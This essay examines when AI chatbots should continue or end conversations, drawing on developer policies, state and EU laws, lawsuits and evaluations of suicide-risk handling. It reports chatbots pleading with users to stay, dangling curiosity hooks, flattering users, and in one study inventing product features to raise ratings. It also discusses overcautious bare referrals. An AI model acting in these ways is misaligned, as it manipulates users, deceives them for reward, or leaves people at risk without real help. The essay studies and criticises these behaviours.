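Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement than on specific rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character and values that Anthropic wants Claude to have, and the company uses it in training. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid flattery, and to avoid fostering "excessive engagement or reliance on itself" where this isn't in the person's genuine interest.

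Askell and colleagues judge reliance by whether the person would endorse it on reflection, which is almost the same as the test for engagement capture. Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but if they have said they want to become a better programmer, the same help may work against them. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Askell and colleagues want Claude to give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of it.

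They also want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone we return to because they do us good, not because we feel compelled to. The comparison helps up to a point, but conversations between friends often end because someone gets tired or has work in the morning. Claude has neither limit, so it would have to end or wind down a chat on purpose when a friend would have stopped to sleep.

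Anthropic prefers judgement to fixed rules. Askell and colleagues argue that training a model on even a narrow rule can change how it behaves elsewhere. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help when emotions come up, even when that didn't suit the person, it might become a model that cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the user. Such a rule would also produce the brush-off that crisis lines try to avoid, in which the helper recites a phone number and ends the conversation.

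But they accept that clear rules are better where mistakes are very costly or where judgement may not be robust enough. Judgement seems unreliable in the case of a plain goodbye, because models give way under emotional pressure as conversations go on, and a company that sells subscriptions has an interest in errors that keep people talking. "Accept a goodbye unless there is a sign of danger" would be short enough for Claude to follow and for anyone outside Anthropic to test, though Claude would still have to judge what counts as a sign of danger.

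Anthropic has also written that it wants to avoid AI systems that exploit emotions "to increase engagement or revenue at the expense of human well-being". In the same post, it notes that Claude isn't designed for emotional support, though people use it that way. When a user mentions suicide or self-harm, Anthropic wants Claude to respond with compassion and, where possible, point the person towards a helpline, a professional, or trusted friends or family.

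### When the chatbot ends the conversation

Claude can also end a conversation itself. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could do this in its chat apps in rare cases of persistent abuse, after attempts to redirect the user had failed, or when a user asked it to. The company introduced the feature mainly because it was unsure whether models might have welfare, whereas the other rules here all concern the user's interests.

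Anthropic directed Claude not to end a chat when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Crisis counsellors would recognise this exception, because people in great distress are sometimes abusive. It works only if Claude notices the risk despite the insults, which may mean asking about it.

After a chat is ended, the user can start a new one straight away, whereas Samaritans bans abusive callers for 90 days. A helpline has stronger reasons to keep someone away because it has volunteers to protect and other callers waiting.

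### Companion apps and chatbots that write first

Makers of companion apps have mostly restricted who may talk to their characters and for how long. Character.AI, which faced lawsuits over the deaths and distress of young users, stopped offering open-ended chats to people under 18 in November 2025. In the weeks before, it had limited them to two hours a day. These limits protect teenagers if the company identifies their age correctly, but they don't help adults whose characters beg them to stay.

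A chatbot can also restart a conversation the user has ended. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that Meta was training customisable chatbots to message people first. According to the report, a bot would follow up only within 14 days of a conversation in which the user had sent at least five messages, and would stop if the user didn't reply to its first follow-up.

Those limits would prevent the dozens of notifications a day that Rauh and colleagues received from Linky. But five messages are weak evidence that somebody wants to hear from a chatbot again. A developer could easily copy the 988 Lifeline, which asks first, by having the chatbot ask before the chat ends whether the user would like a message tomorrow.

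### Twelve American state laws

By September 2026 twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots. New York's, California's and Hawaii's were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws' requirements.

| Duty on the provider | States |
|---|---|
| Tell users clearly that they are talking to an AI system | All 12 |
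| Have a protocol to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services | All 12 |
| Give minors extra protection, generally including measures against manipulative engagement and emotional dependence | All except New York and Rhode Island |
| Escalate when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis | Colorado, Georgia, Oregon |
| Use commercially reasonable methods to estimate users' ages | Colorado, Georgia (in Georgia only where the risk of sexual content justifies it) |

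Most of the laws cover only chatbots that seem human and keep up a relationship over several conversations. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, so they could also apply to general-purpose assistants. That matters because people form romantic attachments to those assistants too. All the laws except Hawaii's exempt business tools and other narrow uses.

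Nearly all the protection against engagement capture is for minors. Tobey and colleagues give points and rewards as an example of the engagement techniques these laws restrict. Washington's House Bill 2225 also restricts simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor shows that they want to end the conversation, cut down their use or delete their account. This almost exactly matches emotional neglect, one of the tactics the Harvard team described. It is less clear that the clause would stop a chatbot from promising one more thing, since that doesn't simulate distress.

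Lawmakers have reason to start with children, who may find it harder to see what an app is doing. But the farewell experiments tested adults, and the replies worked on them. Under most of these laws, a companion app that role-plays grabbing a 17-year-old's arm when she says goodnight may break the law, but it is allowed to do the same once she turns 18.

California's Senate Bill 243 requires a reminder at least every three hours when the provider knows the user is a minor. The reminder must suggest a break and repeat that the chatbot isn't human. New York requires a notice every three hours for users of any age, but it only has to tell them that they are talking to a machine. Three hours is far more than even the heaviest user in the four-week ChatGPT trial averaged in a day. The reminders could reach people who spend whole evenings in role-play, but someone who talks to a companion for two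 hours every night would never see one.

Connecticut forbids offering minors a companion chatbot, rather than requiring reasonable measures, if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. A language model is capable of writing almost anything, so a cautious company might shut out everyone under 18.

The laws on suicide generally require a referral but leave open what the chatbot should do next. A provider could comply by showing a hotline number and then either ending the conversation or changing the subject. Oregon comes closest to addressing this. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, the provider must offer "additional intervention" and use clinical best practices and expertise to decide what that is. A crisis line's intervention would include asking about intent and means, and trying to involve someone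 the person trusts. Nothing in the summary by Tobey and colleagues suggests that any state requires a chatbot to ask those questions.

### Europe's test of dependence

On 17 September 2026 the European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act. Article 14 would require providers of AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use to avoid features that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, sees this as a shift from regulating what a chatbot tells a child to regulating the relationship that develops between them.

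He imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells her it missed her, promises it will always be there and invites her to come back whenever she feels misunderstood. No single message breaks an obvious rule, but after a few months she may be taking all her troubles to the app. A law that only listed forbidden sentences would not cover this, so the Commission has good reason to look at the whole pattern.

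Providers would have to assess the risk before release, but dependence takes time to appear. A company could run a trial like the month-long one by Kirk and colleagues, which compared warmer and cooler chatbots. But its participants were adults, and it couldn't show that the people whose attachment grew had come to any harm. Running such a test on 13-year-olds would mean giving some of them a chatbot that might make them dependent, in order to find out whether it does.

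Roeingh adds that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently, and that a lonely teenager may get real comfort from a companion. He puts bots in the grey area if they act upset when a child leaves, present themselves as irreplaceable or draw the child away from other people. A provider can test for the first behaviour in an afternoon by sending the bot several hundred goodbyes. It would make sense for regulators to start with that behaviour and leave the harder judgements about attachment until the evidence is better.

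Article 14 also doesn't expressly address how companies train their models. That could be a serious gap if training rewards make models warm and clingy. However, a provider would still be responsible for how its model behaves, and a law that named particular training methods might be out of date within a year.

The proposal would stop chatbots from reusing information from a minor's earlier conversations by default, because memory can make a program feel like someone who knows the child. It would allow reuse where safety requires it, which would probably cover notes like the ones about serious safety concerns that ChatGPT now carries between conversations.

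Providers would have to keep monitoring the risks after release, though the smallest companies would be exempt. The exemption is questionable because the harms show up late and a handful of people can run a companion app with a great many young users.

### China's draft on leaving

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft measures for comment on AI services that imitate human personalities and interact emotionally with users. The draft required services to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. It required providers of emotional companionship to offer a convenient way to exit and barred them from obstructing users who asked to stop, whether by pressing a button or typing the request. It also barred them from making dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal.

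The exit rule is the most useful of these, and unlike most of the American provisions, it wasn't limited to children. It would cover the pleading, and also the curiosity hook if "one more thing" counts as an obstruction. An inspector could check compliance without measuring anyone's attachment.

The draft made a kind of exception for suicide. If a user clearly expressed an intention to kill themselves, a human was to take over the conversation and the provider was to notify a guardian or emergency contact. Crisis lines do something similar, but they try gentler steps first. A user who knew that disclosing suicidal intent would bring in a stranger and alert her family might decide not to disclose it.

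### The case against time limits

Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, opposes much of this legislation. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) advises lawmakers not to regulate time limits, spread a narrative of addiction or scapegoat sycophancy. She thinks legislators are copying failed social media rules, and warns that nearly 100 state bills on chatbots could leave companies to comply with a patchwork of laws without making children safer.

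Ambrose would rather have parents set the limits. A bill that Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026 would let parents cap their children's time and switch off rewards and push notifications. She considers the bill flawed but approves of this part. She also wants lawmakers to address conversations in which children talk about suicide, and to fund more research.

The evidence on chatbot use supports her on time limits. Minutes are a poor guide to harm, and a legal cap would cut off a student revising for an exam along with one who can't stop role-playing. Parents can at least tell the two apart, if they know about the chats. Her warning about addiction is a reasonable caution against claiming too much, since nobody has shown how common compulsive use is. But some users say they tried to stop and failed, and lawmakers who take those accounts seriously have reason for concern.

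She is less convincing on sycophancy. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o showed that a developer's training choices can make a chatbot markedly more flattering, so it is reasonable to hold the developer responsible for the result. Parental controls also do nothing for lonely adults.

### The Raine case

The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death tests the rule that an assistant should stay with a suicidal user. His parents amended their complaint in October 2025 to allege that OpenAI had weakened its guidance before he died. According to the complaint, OpenAI originally instructed ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, but in May 2024, shortly before releasing GPT-4o, it replaced that instruction with one not to change the subject or quit the conversation. The parents argue that this kept their son talking to ChatGPT when it should have stopped. They also allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding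 in his family and gave him information about methods of suicide.

OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In its answer, filed in November 2025, the company argued that he had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT, that he had got around its safeguards and broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

The disputed guidance resembles what crisis lines do. A counsellor doesn't hang up when a caller mentions suicide, and a chatbot that ended the conversation might drive away the people least willing to talk to anyone else. The guidance reportedly also called for encouraging users to seek support and offering crisis resources. But a counsellor stays on the line to find out how much danger the caller is in and to get other people involved. If the parents' account is right, ChatGPT kept the conversation going without doing either effectively,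 and at times did the opposite.

OpenAI cites more than 100 referrals as evidence that its safeguards worked, but the figure is also evidence that a referral may achieve little. A chatbot that gave a hotline number 100 times would have met the basic duty in all twelve state laws each time. A counsellor would have tried something else by the second or third refusal, such as asking who was in the house. As part of its parental controls, OpenAI now notifies parents when its system detects that a teenager may be in acute distress, but only if the family has already linked their accounts. This is the nearest thing in ChatGPT to a counsellor's call to a relative.

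## How should an assistant decide whether to continue or close?

Developers' rules and the new laws mostly list what an assistant should avoid. They leave open what it should write when a user types goodnight, or has been talking for three hours with no sign of stopping. Five simple tests could guide that choice. Each gives a good answer in only some conversations, so an assistant needs several of them and an order for applying them.

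### Five tests and where each one fails

The simplest rule is that when a user says she is going, the assistant says goodbye and adds nothing. This would prevent every farewell tactic in the Harvard audit. There is also some evidence that people do better when they control the ending. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online communities of AI companion users, found that people reached closure more easily when they had ended the relationship themselves and the ending was clearly final.

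Letting users go whenever they signal that they want to leave can be dangerous, though. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test for AI companions, marks a character down if it pressures users to continue after they have said they want to stop. In one dialogue it labels safe, a man with an overdrawn account, worn out by his divorce and his parents, tells a bartender that he wants to pay and walk home alone. The bartender closes the tab and tells him to get home safe. That is a good reply to a tired man, but it would be a terrible one if he had added that nobody would have to worry about him after tonight, which could be a sign that he was suicidal.

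People also stop for different reasons. *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026), an evaluation of chatbots as emotional companions, distinguishes between users who feel settled, users who can't face any more of the conversation, and users whose conversation is going in circles. Any of them might say "I should go." A rule of obeying exit signals also gives an assistant no guidance when the user never tries to leave.

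A second test is whether the next turn has a purpose and an end point. The crisis counsellor who wanted ten more minutes passed this test because she needed a safety plan and could stop once she had one. But a purpose is easy to invent, and some good conversations, such as an evening's chat about films, have none. Companionship also has no obvious end point. Knox and colleagues note that no widely accepted design principles require AI companions to include endings or ways to disengage.

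Asking whether the user would be glad tomorrow of the next turn comes closest to the definition of engagement capture. The answer can depend on when one asks. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian et al., 2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals about cases in which a chatbot had refused to discuss something or redirected the user. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, respondents rated the immediate effect at 3.49 and the long-term effect at 4.07. These ratings were mostly guesses about other people's cases, but one user interviewed for the study had been angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, and later decided that it had been right.

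An assistant has to guess what the user will think of the conversation tomorrow, and a user can also be glad of something that is harming him. For example, a man whose chatbot calls him a genius will probably still be pleased about it the next day.

The fourth test is whether the assistant could openly tell the user its reason. It could say "I'm asking because you said you might not be here next week," but not "I'm holding back the last tip so that you'll write again." This test helps identify the curiosity hook, which users don't much resent and which the other tests might miss. However, a chatbot trained to keep people talking can produce a kind but false reason as fluently as a true one, so the test is probably more useful to developers reviewing a model's replies than to a model reviewing its own.

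Finally, an assistant could ask whether the turn leads the user towards other people and help. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that in a crisis a chatbot should be a bridge to human contact. But an assistant that tried to be one in every conversation would be insufferable. One man told Tang and colleagues that he felt "infantilized" when he mentioned that a drink left him more tired now that he was older, and the chatbot told him to see a doctor. Another user, who saves her limited energy for the people she can see, said that losing ChatGPT wouldn't give her a fuller social life: "It would just mean I was more alone and more sad."

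### A proposed order

An assistant could combine the tests by taking the most urgent first and leaving the most speculative until last. The following order is a proposal, which nobody has yet tried out:

1. Look for signs of danger in the whole conversation as well as in the last message. If there are any, ask about them directly, even if the user has just said goodbye.
2. If there is no sign of danger and the user wants to stop, say goodbye. Don't ask a question or raise a new subject.
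3. If the user hasn't tried to leave, give her everything she came for at once. Continue only for a purpose she would recognise, and know what would complete it. Company is a good enough purpose if she is the one keeping the conversation going.
4. Before inviting another message, check that there is a true reason for the invitation that the assistant could tell her. If there isn't, leave it out.
5. If personal conversations become very long or very frequent, consider whether she will be glad of them later and whether they leave room for other people. If that seems doubtful, say so and suggest a next step, but let her decide.

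The assistant should check for danger first because an unnecessary question takes a few seconds and annoys the user a little, while failing to ask a necessary one could lead to a death. It should consider a goodbye next because that is the clearest evidence of what the user wants, and an assistant that first looked for a purpose in continuing could nearly always find one. The assistant knows least about how the user will feel tomorrow and who else is in her life. Its guesses about these may change what it says, but they are too weak to justify refusing to talk to her.

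### A finished homework task

A student has been checking her algebra, and her last answer is correct. A caring reply is "Yes, that's right, and so is your working." A reply meant to keep her talking is "Correct! But there's one mistake that costs most students marks on this topic. Want to know what it is?"

If the mistake matters, the assistant should mention it in the first reply. The teaser fails the fourth step because its only purpose is to get the user to send another message. The checklist in *EUDAIMONIA* would also flag subtler hooks, such as "We should talk about this next time", a request to come back and report, or a personal sign-off after a factual question. It makes an exception for users who have asked for a chatty companion.

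The same checklist counts "I'm always here for you" as a hook. A crisis counsellor has good reason to say something similar when she reminds a caller that he can ring again tonight, but an assistant has no such reason after helping someone with a page of algebra.

### A lonely user who talks every night

Suppose a man who has moved to a new city for a remote job talks to an assistant every night until he goes to bed. When he says goodnight, a caring reply is "Goodnight. I hope the meeting goes well." A reply meant to keep him talking is "Already? I've been looking forward to this all day. Tell me one more thing first."

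No single evening looks wrong, so an assistant following only the first four steps would let him carry on like this for years. Only the fifth step concerns the pattern, and it requires the assistant to remember earlier conversations. Raising the subject when he says goodnight would keep him up, so the assistant could instead open a later conversation with "We've talked every night this month, and you've said you miss having people around. Shall we start with that climbing club you mentioned?" It should do this only occasionally, because a nightly reminder to make friends would be hard to bear.

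How many evenings he spends this way matters less than what they replace. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 Americans who used general-purpose assistants for emotional support, some of them through interviews, diaries and focus groups over six months. Most had started with practical tasks and drifted into personal ones, often without noticing. For most of them, the chatbot filled gaps, such as when a therapist was unavailable or a worry seemed too small to bring to a friend. One participant wished they had a person to talk things through with.

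An assistant that simply went quiet would not help someone in that position. Ajmani and colleagues suggest watching for repeated disclosures of crisis, sustained avoidance of people, and use that replaces healthier ways of coping. If the man has joined the climbing club and still likes to chat at ten, the assistant has no reason to bring it up again. It can also stop adding a question to every reply. Chen and Hiniker point out that people in loving relationships don't add one to every reply.

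### A hint of suicide, then a goodbye

A woman asking an assistant about a tax form mentions that her family would be better off without her. Twenty minutes later she writes, "Anyway, thanks for everything. Goodbye." A caring reply is "Before you go, you said your family would be better off without you. Are you thinking about killing yourself?" A manipulative reply is "Please don't leave. I need you, and nobody else understands you like I do."

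Both replies delay her, but her answer to the question lets the assistant decide whether to close. If she says no, and that fits the rest of what she has written, the assistant can thank her for answering, give her a crisis contact in case things change, and say goodbye. If she says yes, it needs to know whether she means to act tonight, whether she has the means nearby and who is in the house. It should help her reach one of those people or a crisis line. If she is about to act or has already begun, it should urge her to call emergency services at once. Asking about suicide is unlikely to give her the idea. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) cites clinical research in which such questions didn't induce suicidal thoughts and may have reduced them.

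Most leading models now handle an explicit disclosure well at first. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes earlier research in which 48 percent of commercial chatbot apps failed to direct suicidal users to emergency services. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* reports on 2,550 scripted conversations run with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The chatbots recommended outside help in every conversation, and did so in their first reply in 99.7 percent of cases. The two studies tested different kinds of product, so the difference in their results isn't a reliable measure of progress.

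Companion apps still do much worse than most general-purpose assistants. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim et al., 2026) had an AI model play six people in a suicidal crisis, in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. A second AI model counted harmful behaviours, such as validating hopeless beliefs and displacing other people in the user's life. It found an average of 15.1 per conversation on Character.AI and Replika, and 5.0 on four general-purpose assistants. One of the Character.AI characters was a deliberately hostile "Bully Cheerleader", but even the best-behaved companion averaged 12.0. Grok 4.3 also averaged 12.0, which accounts for about 60 percent of the general-purpose total. GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4.

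### When the user refuses a referral

The 17 chatbots differed most after the user refused help. The simulated user turned down up to ten referrals with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals. In all five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer one stopped sooner.

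Neither the Claude models nor Gemini 3.7 Flash responded the way a good crisis worker would. After a user refused a referral, the Claude models asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply but rarely mentioned other help again. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the referral, but it asked about safety in only 0.7 percent of its replies once the user changed the subject. Across all the chatbots, only 2 percent of the replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the user from seeking it.

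The chatbots that dropped the referral sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's support. After one refusal, Claude Opus 5 wrote, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It asked about safety in the same reply, but no longer suggested that the user contact anyone else. The researchers say it is unclear how persistent a chatbot should be. Their simulated user wanted to keep talking, so the results can't show how the chatbots would respond to a user who said goodbye.

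A chatbot can also fail by disengaging. Judd and colleagues asked 43 therapists and trainees to play clients in conversations with an open model, OLMo-2-32b. The clients revealed one more risk factor for suicide with each message. The model invited them to say more in only 14 percent of its replies, and did so less often as the signs of risk accumulated. The study tested only one model, from 2025, and most of the 2026 chatbots readily offered to keep talking.

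### Does a bare referral feel like abandonment?

Being referred to a crisis line can feel like rejection. A mental health professional told Tang and colleagues that merely giving a crisis number could make people feel "the AI is hanging up on them". Another thought that someone already hopeless might conclude that even the AI didn't want to help. The professionals still generally favoured referring people, because they considered a chatbot's own advice too unpredictable in a crisis. The researchers interviewed only six users and ten professionals, and drew their cases from online reports, which lean towards bad experiences, so we can't tell from their study how often referrals feel like rejection.

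Ajmani and colleagues collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot kept recommending it. One person grew frustrated at repeatedly being told to call a helpline, and went to sleep. But 60 percent took some other useful step: 22 percent used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20 percent sought professional care and 18 percent talked to someone they knew.

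Those figures are encouraging, but the group was small. Most were satisfied with the chatbot, only four described active suicidal thoughts, and the survey couldn't include anyone who had died. Testimonials from people who credit ChatGPT with saving their lives have the same limitation. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) presents these alongside harmful replies revealed in lawsuits. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* found no research that followed young people over time to see how talking to a chatbot affected their risk of suicide or whether they sought help.

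Until there is such research, the best guide is what clinicians do when someone says no. The assistant could ask the woman what puts her off calling. If she is afraid of the police, it can tell her that 988 centres have sent emergency services on about 2 percent of calls. If she hates the phone, it can ask whether she would prefer to text. One professional in the study by Tang and colleagues thought this choice would remind people that they have some control. If she won't contact a service at all, the assistant can help her write two lines to her sister. Each attempt deals with a different obstacle, so she doesn't hear the same number ten times. If she insists on going, the assistant should leave her with a way to reach help and not plead.

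### A theory that grows with every reply

A man believes he has found a pattern in prime numbers that explains gravity. The assistant keeps helping him extend the theory, and by the third night it also covers consciousness. A reply meant to keep him talking would be "You may be the first person to see this. Shall we work out what it means for free will?" A caring reply would be "I've been more enthusiastic than the evidence justifies. So far the theory hasn't predicted anything we could check. Could you put the central claim on one page and show it to a physicist before we add anything else?"

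Most of the tests fail in this case. He never tries to leave, there is always a next step, he will be delighted tomorrow, and the assistant could say openly that it is continuing because he finds the work exciting. The useful test is whether the conversation leads him to other people. Having someone else check the work is useful whether he is right or wrong, and it gives the work an end point.

The assistant should speak up early, because models often give in to users who keep insisting. It should also apply the first step, so if he has mentioned that he hasn't slept for days or that he has been chosen to reveal the theory, it should ask about that before discussing any more physics.

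A developer who rewarded long conversations might make this case worse. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* found that messages in which the chatbot ascribed grand significance to something were among the seven kinds most strongly associated with the conversation continuing for longer afterward. Like the study's finding about romantic messages, this is only a correlation.

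### Grief at three in the morning

A woman whose husband died last month can't sleep, and nobody she knows is awake. A caring reply is "I'm sorry. Would you like to tell me about him?" A reply meant to keep her coming back is "You don't need to wake anyone. I can be here every night, and I could talk to you the way he did."

Here the assistant should keep talking. Nearly a third of the people surveyed by Ajmani and colleagues had no friend or professional available at the time, and one had turned to ChatGPT after their father's death. A pop-up suggesting a break would be cruel. The test about other people still applies, but the assistant might wait until she has talked for a while and then ask whom she would like to hear from in the morning. One person in the survey called the chatbot a "life-saving bridge" because it had helped them hold on until they could phone their therapist.

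This conversation can end while she is still grieving. If she grows calmer and says she might try to sleep, the assistant should wish her goodnight. If she keeps going over the same hour at the hospital, it could gently say so and suggest that she rest. If anything she says hints at suicide, it should ask once whether she has thought of ending her life, because research that Ajmani and colleagues cite found that suicide attempts peak between midnight and three. The assistant can also mention that a crisis line would be open and would give her another person to talk to, while it keeps talking with her.

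### What doesn't carry over from crisis lines

Much of the first step comes from crisis lines, but a chatbot works under different conditions. A counsellor who isn't sure whether a caller is safe can ask a supervisor during the call, while an assistant usually has to decide alone, within seconds. It also generally can't send help, so it has to rely on persuading the user to act.

The assistant also usually can't check on the user the next day, so it may never learn what happened after she said goodbye. It may not know that she hinted at suicide last week, although ChatGPT now keeps notes on some serious safety concerns. A professional in the study by Tang and colleagues pointed out another difference. When she reports a client's suicidal intent, the client often feels betrayed, but she can try to repair the relationship at later sessions. A user who feels betrayed by a chatbot may just open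 another one.

An assistant is always available, so a user who leaves too soon can be back in a minute without waiting in a queue. This makes it easier to let her go when there is no sign of danger. But it also means that the assistant has to decide when to stop based only on the user's interests.

Crisis lines can also ask everyone about suicide, because people expect the question there. Most people who use ChatGPT want something else. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15 percent of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) put that at more than 1.35 million people. That is far too many to ignore, but an assistant needs some reason to ask, because asking every user each week would reach more than 600 people without such signs for each person who had shown them.

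An assistant can at least make a crisis line easier to reach. OpenAI has added one-click messages to local crisis services, so someone who has decided to get in touch doesn't have to search for a number, though people in a crisis may not use them.

### Is it paternalistic to close a chat?

A fair objection to hard limits is that an adult can spend her evenings as she likes, and a company that cuts off a conversation for her own good treats her like a child. The proposed order mostly avoids this objection because it never ends a conversation against an adult's wishes just for being long. She can still write again if the assistant leaves out a teaser or a needless question.

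The fifth step involves an opinion about her life, which she may find intrusive. But a friend would say something too, and she can tell the assistant to drop the subject. Going further would be hard to justify. Vecchione and colleagues describe continued use as a constrained choice, since many participants knew the risks and carried on because other support was unaffordable or out of reach. One had stopped looking for a therapist because she couldn't afford even a reduced rate. Locking that participant out of the chatbot would have taken away one of her few remaining options.

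Delaying a goodbye is a more serious interference, and only the danger justifies it. In an interview with Psychiatric Times (2025), the psychologist Ursula Whiteside describes people with overwhelming suicidal urges as being in an altered state of consciousness, in which the mind fixates on escaping the pain. The 988 Lifeline gives similar narrowed thinking as a reason for sometimes overriding a refusal. This state justifies asking a direct question and making a real effort to involve somebody else. It doesn't justify lying to the user or making them feel guilty, which would also give them good reason not to mention suicide next time.

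A company can also have selfish reasons for closing a chat. Under a flat subscription, a user who talks all night costs it money, and a company worried about lawsuits might prefer that distressed people go elsewhere. If it ends conversations to save computing power or avoid liability, it should say so. Presenting this as care would fail the test of stating reasons openly, as do farewells that pressure users to stay.

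### Can an assistant judge need from text?

The other objection is that the first step requires something models can't do. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) offer the best evidence for this in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*. They worked with three mental health support workers in London to write signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse into a conversation about everyday tasks. The simulated user mentioned all five signs in the last of 21 messages in one version, and one sign every five messages in the other, with passing remarks such as "sorry slow, not sleeping well". The support workers decided how strongly a good assistant should respond, and their answers hardly differed between the two versions.

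| Model | Met the standard when the signs came together | Met the standard when the signs were spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

Models with low figures may still have noticed something. With the signs spread out, GPT-5.5 suggested some kind of support in 71 percent of conversations, but the support workers usually wanted a firmer response. Peart and colleagues also ran the models without the instructions and safety filters that consumer products add. Another Claude model graded the replies, which might have favoured Anthropic's models, though a human who checked a sample agreed closely with its grades.

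So most of these models would often respond too weakly to the student who mentions, during an hour of algebra, that she isn't eating and has stopped going to class. But Claude's results show that text alone can be enough to prompt a good response, at least in short conversations. The other models' weak responses are a reason to improve those models before relying on the first step, and to have the model review the whole conversation when someone says goodbye.

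Professionals who meet people face to face also misjudge risk. Peart and colleagues cite a British analysis of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At their last contact, staff had judged 88 percent of them to be at low or no immediate risk. This shows that people should put little trust in an impression, though it doesn't make the judgements worthless. Most patients are at low risk, and a large group can produce many deaths even when each person in it is fairly safe.

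The assistant's first step is therefore to ask. To do so, it only has to notice that something might be wrong, which is much easier than working out how much danger the user is in. She can then explain what her messages left unclear. Some people will answer falsely, as some callers to crisis lines probably do. The assistant can make it easier to answer honestly by telling her, accurately, what will happen if she says yes.

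## How could training reward care without rewarding capture?

An assistant will question the woman who hinted at suicide, and let other users go, only if training rewards those replies. In the earlier example of two goodbyes, her conversation had the same rating and length as the conversation with a user who was ending an evening of small talk. The developer has to add a measure that differs between the two conversations, such as how each user judges the conversation the next day.

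Suppose users give that judgement on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer adds half of it to the rating and gives length no weight. With invented figures, the scores look like this:

| User | Reply | Rating at the time | Next-day judgement | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says goodnight after small talk | Close | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Says goodnight after small talk | Continue with a hook | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
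| Says goodbye after hinting at suicide | Close | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Says goodbye after hinting at suicide | Stay and ask | 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.95 |

Training now favours closing the goodnight chat and staying with the user at risk, and it would do so with any weight above 0.1. If the developer kept the old bonus of 0.05 for each further message, closing the goodnight chat would still score higher than the hook, by 0.96 to 0.88. With a bonus above about 0.07, the hook would again score higher.

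A user's judgement the next day comes too late to change that chat, but a developer could collect such judgements from a sample of users, train a reward model to predict them from transcripts, and use the predictions to train the assistant. This works only if the transcripts contain the information the judgements depend on, such as the hint of suicide in this example.

### What hindsight changed in a shopping test

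The best evidence for delayed judgements comes from shopping advice. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary feedback is collected as soon as the conversation ends, when the user has to guess how the chatbot's advice will turn out. The chatbot has just influenced that guess, so it can earn a higher rating by making the user too optimistic.

Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows the rater a simulated outcome before it judges a conversation. A simulated customer asks a chatbot about three products whose features only the chatbot can see, then buys one or none. A second AI model simulates what happens next, such as whether the television the customer bought has the resolution they needed. The rater, also an AI model, compares two of these conversations along with their outcomes, and training proceeds as usual. The chatbot can't raise its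 score by misdescribing the television, because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what it told the customer.

When Liang and colleagues instead trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, its ratings rose while customers' results got worse. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot said that two of the televisions had it when none did. The chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that none of them had 8K.

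The researchers then had 200 people each shop with one of the two chatbots. Each person had a requirement to meet, and rated the chatbot before and after learning whether the purchase met it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
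| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the ratings in the top row would have thought the chatbots equally good. This strongly supports asking later, though the models were small and the researchers set the shoppers' requirements.

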